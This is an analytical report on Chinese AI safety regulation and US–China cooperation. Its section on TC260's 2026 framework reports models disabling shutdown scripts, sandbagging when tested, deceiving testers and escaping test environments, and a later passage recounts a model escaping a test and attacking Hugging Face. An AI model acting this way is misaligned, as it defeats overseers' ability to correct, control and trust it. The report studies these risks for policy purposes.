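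Remler also cites results from other testers. DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful questions about hacking less than half as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, R1 scored 38.6% on the text-only questions, compared with an average of 22.6% for people with training in the subject. A high score combined with weak refusals is worrying, but troubleshooting a procedure on paper is only part of making a weapon, and Remler acknowledges that the risk is unclear. All of these results are for models from 2025 or earlier, so they reflect what companies did before the changes of autumn 2026.

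All of these testers have a stake in the results. CAISI's focus areas include strategic competition with China. Remler worked on AI policy at the State Department, received funding from Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic organisation, and calls for the US government to test Chinese models faster and more often. Remler dismisses cooperation with Beijing on shared risks as "willfully ignorant" of how the Communist Party treats AI safety. Some of the conclusions are stronger than the evidence supports. Remler writes that Chinese developers have "done nothing" about biological risks, but reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking refuse most harmful biology questions.

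Concordia AI has the opposite interest, since it wants foreigners to take Chinese safety work seriously. Yet it and Remler broadly agree that American companies' models were better protected, and Remler's charts of hacking ability rely partly on Concordia AI's own test runs. Those charts may exaggerate the American lead because they mix two testing methods. Concordia AI gave every model the same software and 30 steps to complete each task, while Anthropic and xAI tested their models with their own, more capable software, which raises scores on identical tasks.

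Chinese state testers have also found serious weaknesses, but they rarely identify the models. The 15 coding models in CAICT's 2025 tests resisted requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes only 53.7% of the time, and they rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attacks on their safeguards, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher under attack. CAICT anonymises most of its results (ChinAI, 2026), so customers can't hold a company responsible for them, although the company can still learn from them.

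### What the regulator now says about loss of control

The standards committee TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to accelerate its own improvement, and that people need to watch whether its development could outpace their ability to predict and control it. The committee wants the authorities to keep AI under human control at all times, and supports work on shared international norms for catastrophic risks.

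TC260 is more specific about models that depart from their intended behaviour. It lists models that acquire permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. It cites industry reports of models disabling a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately doing worse after recognising that they were being tested, and breaking out of a test environment into real systems to improve their scores.

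Chinese laboratories have studied all three kinds of behaviour, but the framework doesn't show that their papers persuaded TC260. The third example closely resembles incidents that American companies disclosed in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models entered real systems during tests, so Chinese officials could have reached the same conclusions from news reports. Paul Triolo, who also wrote for Asia Society after the Shanghai conference, sees a deeper change, in which laboratories, standards bodies and governance institutes are forming a network that could become a serious counterpart to foreign safety institutes. But he adds that the network's strongest tester, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has no clear power to demand access to a company's model before release.

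Officials have treated biological risks less consistently. The previous edition of the framework covered AI help with biological weapons, and in September 2026 the CAC flagged both biological misuse and loss of control, according to Concordia AI. But the central government's November 2025 white paper on arms control discussed AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not in its sections on biological and nuclear weapons. CAICT's report that month didn't discuss any of these weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly called the risks important.

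CAICT ranks loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it weighs how severe a harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Loss of control scores very high on severity but low on the other two. Data leaks from chatbots are less severe but already happen, so CAICT ranks them higher. This is a reasonable way to allocate inspectors, but it works badly for a danger that might become likely faster than a regulator can prepare. The incidents of 2026 also weaken the case for rating the likelihood low. CAICT did recommend monitoring loss of control and preparing for it technically.

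Beijing as a whole doesn't seem to have a settled view of AI safety. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published around the May 2026 summit, said the issue had risen much higher on the government's agenda but officials hadn't made up their minds about it. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. TC260's text fits that description, since it treats loss of control as a real danger and also calls promoting innovation the first priority.

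### What is binding

The framework is voluntary guidance. In a state television interview, Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said regulators can still use it as a ruler to measure companies (杭州网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Companies therefore have some reason to follow it, especially if they expect an inspection. Sheehan and Singer also read the previous edition partly as a preview of future standards.

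Officials admit that testing lags behind the written framework. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, lists the CAC's data and technical support centre among the drafters. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing of model guardrails, contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert from a drafting body described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties check the results and regulators carry out spot checks. This system would go well beyond the current review if third parties tested for deception and dangerous biological capabilities, but would change little if they mostly tested for illegal content.

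The legislature has moved slowly. It added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 without creating new duties for companies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, which covers an earlier edition of the framework, the CAC would rather work through TC260's yearly updates than through new binding law, and much academic debate has had limited influence on policy. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has proposed giving the central government legal power to suspend the development of extremely dangerous systems, but acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law. Zhang Linghan, a law professor cited by ChinAI, says that China doesn't require developers to regularly attack their own frontier models to find dangerous behaviour, and relies mainly on researchers'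 ethics and timely reports to the government.

Courts and trade officials may impose stronger duties than the AI regulator does. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under a Supreme People's Court opinion, the provider of a generative AI service is liable only if it was at fault. It also reports that, according to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as a system becomes more autonomous. A court might eventually treat a company's failure to follow TC260's guidance as evidence of fault.

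In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposed rules would ban exports of tools that generate malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities, with advance registration for some exports in the meantime, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

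| Instrument | Legal force | Bearing on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| CAC review before public launch | Binding | Mainly political content, social stability and data |
| AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law | Binding, but adds no duties | General support for AI safety |
| TC260's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Loss of control, deceiving testers, cyberattacks |
| CAICT's model tests | Voluntary | Attack code; deception and loss of control only in part |
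| Supreme People's Court opinion | Guides judges | More care as autonomy rises |
| Export controls on AI | Proposed, with interim registration | Malicious code and vulnerability discovery |

### Political content in the safety standards

The review that companies can't avoid is mostly about content, and their models' answers reflect this. CAISI asked models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations and measured how often the answers repeated Communist Party talking points. In Chinese, the original DeepSeek-R1 did so 9.3% of the time, and an updated version released four months later did so 25.7% of the time. In English, the rate rose from 0.9% to 15.9%. Kimi K2 Thinking scored around 25%, while the American models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%. CAISI ran the models on its own machines, so the results come from the weights, not from a filter in a Chinese app.

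DeepSeek's models followed the party line more closely after an update, while three other companies' reasoning models no longer refused most of the biology requests that their non-reasoning models had refused. The contrast is only suggestive, because the companies and tests differed, but it is what one would expect if developers carefully preserve the behaviour that the CAC checks and pay less attention to other behaviour.

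The standards also mix political control with protection against severe risks. In Framework 3.0, TC260 describes the danger of jailbreaks partly as the output of "illegal information", which in China includes political speech as well as instructions for a bomb. The framework also lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk, because they could cut off supplies of chips and software. When CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek-R1, they reported that 6% of its reasoning touched on sensitive categories and called this a new kind of content security risk. Visible reasoning helps researchers look for deception in a model. But a developer that must keep political content out of that reasoning has a reason to train the model to make its reasoning look harmless, and researchers could then learn less from it.

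Content rules may even make the code that models write less secure. The American security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt mentioned a topic the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Nobody has shown why. Political training might have impaired the model's coding ability as a side effect, which no one in Beijing would have an obvious reason to want.

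Remler concludes that Chinese AI governance is "an instrument of political control" and not about safety in the Western sense. This describes most of the binding rules fairly well, but not TC260's warnings about models that deceive testers or resist shutdown, which have no obvious use for censorship. Such concerns can easily fade when nobody enforces them, as CAICT's record shows. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, tested whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity, but the update for early 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). In ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding interpreted this as a narrowing of scope, though he later found that CAICT had been testing coding models separately.

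### The argument over open weights

Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, and critics regard this as the clearest sign that they don't take severe risks seriously. Chinese developers defend openness partly on safety grounds, arguing in The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) that cybersecurity teams can inspect, modify and deploy an open model for defence. TC260 points out that the company behind a closed model designs the safeguards alone, and that outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. Chinese authorities are also wary of American cyber models that they can't examine, such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026).

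An incident in July 2026 illustrates this argument. After an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, a closed American model refused requests to help with the defence, so the defenders used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance and describes the incident for Asia Society, also sees openness as a long-term national strategy that spreads Chinese technology in developing countries and presents China as a more affordable and reliable supplier than the United States. Laboratory leaders in Shanghai gave Graylin a more commercial explanation and said that the government wasn't pressing them either way.

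The main objection to open models is that nobody can take back or monitor a model once it has been downloaded. Anthropic was able to detect and document a largely automated hacking campaign by a probable Chinese group because the hackers were using Anthropic's own service. If they had run a Chinese model on their own computers, no company would have seen them. Remler argues that the ease of removing safeguards helps criminals as well as states such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. TC260 concedes much of this, listing the removal of safeguards and the impossibility of repairing every copy at once as weaknesses of open models.

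It is less clear how much damage open models have done so far. In one report, CAICT warned about KawaiiGPT, a tool for criminals that spread on the code-sharing site GitHub in September 2025 and took less than five minutes to install. But an analysis that ChinAI cites found such tools technically underwhelming, though useful to low-level hackers. Past harm also becomes a weaker guide to future harm with each generation of models. A tool based on a 2025 model is weak evidence of what someone could do with a model like MiniMax's M4 if the company released it without restrictions.

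By the summer of 2026 the Chinese government was reconsidering its position on open-weight models. In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported analysts' warnings that a regulatory shift might be imminent as models such as GLM-5.2 approached the frontier. Loke expected narrower measures than a ban, such as risk tiers, tests before release and monitoring afterwards. The October export proposal seems to support Loke's view, since it targets particular cyber tools, and Concordia AI thought it didn't mean the end of open weights.

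The staged release of GLM-5.3 and MiniMax's decision to remove some abilities from the public M4 are attempts to keep the benefits of openness while limiting the harm. Both depend on the company's own judgement of when a model is safe enough. A two-month delay protects people only if defenders use the time, and a company that removes a dangerous ability has to ensure that outsiders can't restore it with some fine-tuning. Chinese researchers already work on both problems by testing models' hacking ability and developing ways to make models resist malicious retraining, so a rule requiring such tests before release would give their work a direct use.

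## Joint work between scientists and what rivals can safely share

Scientists in China and the United States write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). But the share of AI research made up of joint papers has fallen since about 2019. Over the same period, senior scientists from both countries have signed several joint statements on severe risks. A statement is easier to produce than a joint experiment because nobody has to share data, code or access to a model.

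### Co-authored papers

Joint US–China AI publications roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, growing by about 13% a year on average, but they grew by only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate since 2010. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which cites these figures from Stanford's AI Index, also links a fall in international collaboration on machine learning between 2020 and 2024 to a decline in US–China work. AI still held up better than science as a whole in 2021, when joint US–China papers across all fields fell by 5% while overall international collaboration rose by 7%, according to a Japanese government analysis cited by ETO.

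Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They date the peak of international collaboration to between 2017 and 2021 and describe the years since 2022 as a period of "strategic bifurcation", in which researchers cluster around either China or the United States. Marina Zhang's *The AI Science Separation* (The Wire China, 2026) dates the peak of the US–China partnership to 2019. Collaboration between the two countries on technical research in general peaked in the same year, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, though the United States remains China's largest research partner.

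The evidence on safety research is older. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner on American AI safety papers and still held that position in 2022, the last year with complete data. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author. The data end before Chinese frontier safety research began growing rapidly, so they can't show whether joint work grew with it. Some joint work continues, such as that by Chinese and American universities on the protein-design benchmark SafeProtein.

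Research can also cross the border without a joint paper. The Shanghai AI Laboratory was able to run American tests for lying and hacking because anyone can download them. Ideas may also pass between the two countries through others. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that Japan, Canada, France and several others built closer research ties with both China and the United States between 2000 and 2021. But downloading a test doesn't let researchers ask its designers why two laboratories got different scores, and it doesn't give officials a foreign expert whose judgement they have learned to trust.

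### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together prominent scientists from China and the West. Signatories include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua and the Canada-based Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings: Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025.

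In 2023 the signatories called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance, and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety, according to *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024). In Beijing the following March, they set out specific red lines for the technology in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which urged governments to enforce them through domestic rules and international collaboration. The dangers covered included AI systems that replicate autonomously or deceive regulators.

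In Venice, the scientists discussed enforcement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* proposed that developers should have to show their own country's authorities that a system won't cross the red lines. An international body could set standards for checking how each country applies this rule, and countries could deny market access to those that don't comply. In Shanghai, the participants focused on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend.

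The signatures show that some of China's most senior computer scientists will publicly endorse specific limits on AI. They are weaker evidence of what Chinese scientists in general think, since people who attend a meeting on extreme risks are probably more worried than their colleagues.

The Beijing red lines also need definitions that both sides can test. Otherwise, two governments could adopt the scientists' wording and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a line. For example, if "autonomous replication" includes a model copying its own files when told to, Fudan's researchers found models that had crossed that line by December 2024. But their experiments did not come close to showing that a model could spread and survive on the open internet against resistance, which is a stricter definition of the term.

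### The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report

Singapore has hosted two larger meetings to agree on which safety problems researchers should work on. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in April 2025, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The second, in May 2026, drew a similar number from 13 countries. The organisers circulated a draft based on earlier reviews and revised it over several rounds of comments.

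*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT (the Chinese industry ministry's think tank), as well as from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five of the 14 members of its steering committee work at Chinese institutions, including Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and four work at American ones. British, Japanese, South Korean and EU government AI offices also took part. The list identifies nobody from the American government or China's internet regulator, so apparently neither took part, though they would matter most in an agreement on testing.

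On biological weapons, the contributors prioritise studies of how much a model helps a would-be attacker, methods that permanently remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models, and worldwide screening of orders for synthetic DNA. On loss of control, they want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and red lines clear enough to apply in practice. In 2026 they added a fourth main area, preparing society for harm that developers fail to prevent, alongside risk assessment, safer development and control after release.

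Agreeing that a problem deserves research is much easier than researching it together. The participants left policy out of scope and committed no money, so a Chinese and an American laboratory could both follow the agenda for years without sharing any work. A shared agenda can still save effort, and scientists in either country can show it to funders who doubt that the other side takes a problem seriously.

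The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews the science of AI capabilities and risks. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the second edition, published in February 2026, the largest global collaboration on AI safety so far. China and the United States were among 30 countries that worked on the interim version in May 2024, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI co-wrote both that version and the 2025 edition.

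In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University draws on the report's 2026 edition to argue that the two countries should discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. A literature review suits rivals well because they can debate published evidence without revealing anything new, but it can't settle questions that depend on unpublished tests.

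### The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track 2 dialogue since October 2019. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired senior American officer, started it. By June 2026 the teams had held 14 rounds.

Most of their work has concerned military AI. Real cases were scarce, so the teams used invented scenarios, such as autonomous weapons in the deep ocean or a large language model advising a commander in battle (Xiao and Zhu, 2024, *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*). They invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the teams agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight and that people must make the final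 decision to use nuclear weapons.

The two sides also found that they were using the same words differently, and set up a working group on terminology. Xiao and Zhu write that its exchanges "resulted in consensus on 25 terms", although the teams still disagreed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. But Brookings reports that when the teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, they compared definitions from their own governments' agencies and did not try to write shared ones. Each side then published its own glossary. The "consensus" may therefore have been on which terms needed defining, or on what each side meant by them, rather than on 25 common definitions.

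The teams later turned to AI risks. At the February 2025 round they proposed 20 terms and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American team has since updated, defines loss of control as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or replicates itself.

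Li Qiang, a Chinese specialist in military law, wrote the Chinese entry in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Li found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and proposed one that applies if either the system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended or people can't effectively supervise it and intervene. The second condition is close to the American definition, but the first is much broader. A delivery robot that keeps going to the wrong address would meet the first condition even if its owner could switch it off at any time.

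Li also counts it as "loss of control" when knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons gets out of hand, for instance when terrorists get it from a model. Americans would usually call that misuse. If the two governments promised to report every "loss of control" to each other, American officials might not think to report such a case, even though Chinese officials might expect them to.

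The American glossary, for its part, defines catastrophic risk too narrowly. The risk must be one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. In the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, so an engineered disease that killed one million Americans would fall far below that threshold. The definitions are unofficial, and negotiators would have to choose their own number, which would surely be lower.

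### Where official documents overlap

Scientists who volunteer for a dialogue may agree with each other more than their governments do. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares documents that institutions in each country wrote for a domestic audience. It covers 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including regulations, standards, company white papers and technical reports on new models. It excludes international declarations because diplomats have reasons to sound agreeable in them.

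Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and labeled 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese, by risk or type of governance. Two authors then independently rated the overlap on each topic and discussed any disagreements. They rated the overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also important differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings.

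| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; robustness; bias; interpretability | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; liability; limits on data and computing power; pilot projects |

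Chinese and American documents overlapped most on ordinary product quality. On dangerous capabilities, both mentioned chemical and biological weapons and malicious code, but American documents did so more often and discussed self-replication and escape from human control far more. Similar terms could also refer to different tests. CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. It was checking whether a model produced forbidden text, whereas the American government wanted to know how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find online.

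Siddiqui and colleagues recommended separate talks for different subjects. Governments would discuss dangerous capabilities and how to keep them from terrorists and criminals, while standards bodies would deal with the reliability of commercial products. Industry groups would work on labelling AI-generated content, and Track 2 groups could explore newer ideas such as using AI to test other AI systems.

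The comparison is already out of date. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and one of the most important, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, is no longer in force. China's position has changed too, since TC260's 2026 framework covers deception of testers and resistance to shutdown in some detail. A new comparison might well find more Chinese material on loss of control, and would need an almost entirely new set of American documents. Siddiqui and colleagues also caution that talks wouldn't necessarily do the most good in areas of agreement. Two governments that already agree on reliability may gain less from discussing it than from a difficult discussion of biological weapons.

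### Four ways that sharing can backfire

Safety research can help a rival even when everyone involved means well. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks:

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them safer but also much more useful.
- It could help one country more than the other, most obviously if the leader teaches the follower something.
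- It could expose other secrets. To estimate whether a model could black out a city, researchers may need to know the weak points of its electricity grid.
- It could give someone an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

They apply these risks to four areas of research and judge two to be easier for rivals to work on together.

| Area | Judgement | Main reason | What could still go wrong |
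|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Easier | It mostly confirms claims that a developer has already made | Inspectors learn about chips or security; a hidden backdoor lets one side fake compliance |
| Protocols and good practice | Easier | They mostly write down what both sides already know | A country steers standards to favour its own companies |
| Shared infrastructure | Harder | The same computers and software can build more capable models | Misuse of computing power; tampering |
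| Evaluations | Harder | Good tests can show how to get more out of a model | Leaks about weapons or national networks; access to the other side's models |

Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model, and it need not reveal how to train a better one. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others photograph their territory from the air, but only with certified cameras of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that a backdoor would be hard to hide.

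Protocols include definitions of an AI incident, rules for reporting one, and standards for protecting model weights. Two countries can agree that a developer must store weights securely without explaining how their own companies do it.

The ratings are too coarse to decide a particular case. Inspect, the British testing software, counts as infrastructure, but Bucknall and colleagues see little danger of it exposing secrets, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory already uses it. Evaluations range from checks for false statements, which are fairly harmless to share, to tests of weapons knowledge. This explains how the 2026 Singapore Consensus could cite the same research when it listed "risk evaluations" among the areas of mutual interest.

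Bucknall and colleagues don't argue against cooperation on the harder areas, and they leave its benefits for others to assess. All of them list affiliations in Western countries. A Chinese group might rank the dangers differently, perhaps worrying more about foreign inspectors in data centres than about losing test methods.

The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental explosion could have killed people in both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the technology they protect.

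### Sharing a test or sharing its results

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each want to know whether the other's newest, unreleased model can break into a hospital's computer network without human help. The laboratories could exchange methods, meaning the simulated networks, the scoring rules, and the instructions and tools that get the best performance from a model. Or they could exchange results, such as "our model broke into 9 of the 20 networks".

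| Risk | Exchanging methods | Exchanging results |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI everywhere | Developers may train models to do well on the test | Small, though a high score shows others what is possible |
| Helping one side more | The best instructions and tools could improve the rival's model at once | The score tells the rival how far ahead or behind it is |
| Exposing other secrets | Serious if the simulation copies a real hospital, slight if it is invented | Serious if a full record reveals an unrepaired flaw, slight if it is only a score |
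| An opening for harm | The test software could contain a backdoor | A laboratory could report a false score |

Elicitation techniques, which are used to get the best performance from a model, are the most sensitive part of the method. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks. Developers later built the same idea into their products. A laboratory that discovers an equally effective technique for hacking would have good reason to keep it secret.

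But a test result is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. In this example, the American model might break into three networks when given simple instructions and nine when given the laboratory's best tools. If the two sides had agreed to treat six or more as dangerous, the same model would count as safe in one test and dangerous in the other. The Chinese laboratory would need to know which set-up produced the score, but the set-up is what the Americans would least want to share.

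Laboratories could partly solve this by sharing invented networks, scoring rules and a basic set of public tools, while keeping their best elicitation techniques private. Each laboratory would also test its model with its own tools and report only whether it had passed the agreed threshold. Open Skies similarly limited the resolution of cameras. This arrangement gives away little, but the other side has to trust the private test. A laboratory could make a weak effort or instruct its model to do badly, and Chinese researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform.

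The problem is much smaller for open-weight models, because both sides can run the tests themselves and there is no secret score to protect. Biology tests are harder to share than hacking tests in one respect, because a realistic question about a pathogen may itself be dangerous, while a hacking test can use an invented network instead of a real hospital's. The two sides could start by sharing the design of a biology study, such as the number of novices and the help the control group gets, without sharing the questions.

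### Barriers to contact

In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, published rules that appeared to exclude any institution in a broad American sanctions database, which includes Huawei and SenseTime. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The China Association for Science and Technology accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange, according to Yicai's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*.

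The organisers apologised within four days. They had meant to apply a narrower list, which The Wire China describes as aimed at drug traffickers and terrorist groups, and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers. The Chinese association still refused to count papers at the 2026 conference as achievements when it assesses scientists. One Chinese researcher said many colleagues had decided not to submit because they feared a paper there would look "politically incorrect" and harm their careers. Chinese researchers had presented more papers than Americans at NeurIPS the year before, so a boycott would affect a large part of the field, including people who work on safety.

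Before working with a foreign partner, American academics may have to check the partner's military ties and consult sanctions lists and a list of controlled exports, which includes some encryption software. Bucknall and colleagues point out that such checks rarely consider the details of a particular technology. A university's lawyers can therefore establish whether a partner is on a list without learning whether a set of test questions is dangerous.

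Fear of suspicion can stop contact that the rules allow. The China Initiative, an American programme against economic espionage that began under the first Trump administration, came to target mainly scholars of Chinese heritage. It has ended, but Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that people still worry about even giving a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading public university said that "everyone tends to overreact" to stay safe, and that applicants from Tsinghua and Peking University had become very hard to find. Visa restrictions also keep some Chinese scientists away. The Biden administration also narrowed the two countries' science agreement, so the trend spans both parties.

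Chinese law restricts what can leave the country. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* identifies both China's Data Security Law and American worries about Chinese access to US data as obstacles to sharing data. Both governments consider human genomic data sensitive, which could complicate joint work on biological risks. The export controls Beijing proposed in October 2026 could affect cyber research more directly, because a realistic hacking test may need the kinds of tools they cover. Unless the final rules exempt safety research, a Chinese laboratory might need permission to send its test to an American one, or be unable to send it at all.

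Meeting in a third country avoids some of these problems. A Huawei employee contributed to the Singapore Consensus in May 2026, two months after the NeurIPS dispute. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams held two rounds of talks a year, even when US–China relations were at their worst, by choosing neutral venues. Such meetings work well for comparing definitions and priorities, but a joint experiment takes months of exchanging code and data, and researchers have to do most of that from home, under their own countries' rules.

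## What the two governments have agreed

The Chinese and American governments have agreed on much less than the scientists who signed the Beijing red lines did, and nothing they have agreed on limits what a developer in either country may build or release. Between November 2023 and early December 2026, the two governments jointly warned that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm, said that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, set up a dialogue on AI and promised to create a channel for reporting serious incidents.

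| Date | Occasion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | Declaration on frontier AI risks, signed with 26 other countries and the EU |
| 14 May 2024 | Officials' talks, Geneva | No joint text |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | Statement on human control over nuclear weapons use |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump's visit to Beijing | Agreement to hold government talks on AI |
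| 20 September 2026 | Economic and trade talks, New York | Discussion of an incident channel |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi's visit to Washington | A dialogue and an incident channel |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | Reported understanding on humans in military decisions |

### Bletchley and Geneva

Britain hosted the Bletchley summit and led work on the declaration. Gina Raimondo, then the American commerce secretary, and Wu Zhaohui, a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, both spoke at the opening. The signatories warned that the most capable general-purpose models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentioned both deliberate misuse and problems of control. No later agreement between China and the United States alone describes the dangers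 in as much detail.

The declaration doesn't require anyone to test a model. It also doesn't define an unacceptable risk or provide a way to check what a country is doing. On the summit's second day, the United States, Britain and several allies, but not China, backed a plan for governments to test new models with the leading companies before release.

Two weeks later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva the following May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. According to the separate accounts the governments published afterward, the Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions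 on their AI industry. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no date for another meeting.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments included the nuclear commitment in their accounts of the meeting, so there is little doubt that both accepted it.

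Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement. The talks came first, but the leaders' advisers had six months and several other channels in which to work on the statement.

The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret radar signals or recommend a response. If it reported an attack that wasn't happening, a president with full control of the decision might order a launch in response. The leaders also didn't say how either country could check what the other had built into its command systems.

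According to Concordia AI, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested that other nuclear powers, such as Britain, France and Russia, could join the commitment, and that China and the United States could add detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree which uses are acceptable. As of early December 2026, the original statement was still the only commitment on nuclear weapons and AI that both governments had published.

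### Two years without talks

The two governments held no follow-up to the Geneva meeting under Biden, and Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 with a different policy on AI. At the Paris AI summit the next month, China signed the closing statement but the United States did not. That July, the Trump administration published an AI plan that included countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, China's premier proposed a new world organisation for AI cooperation.

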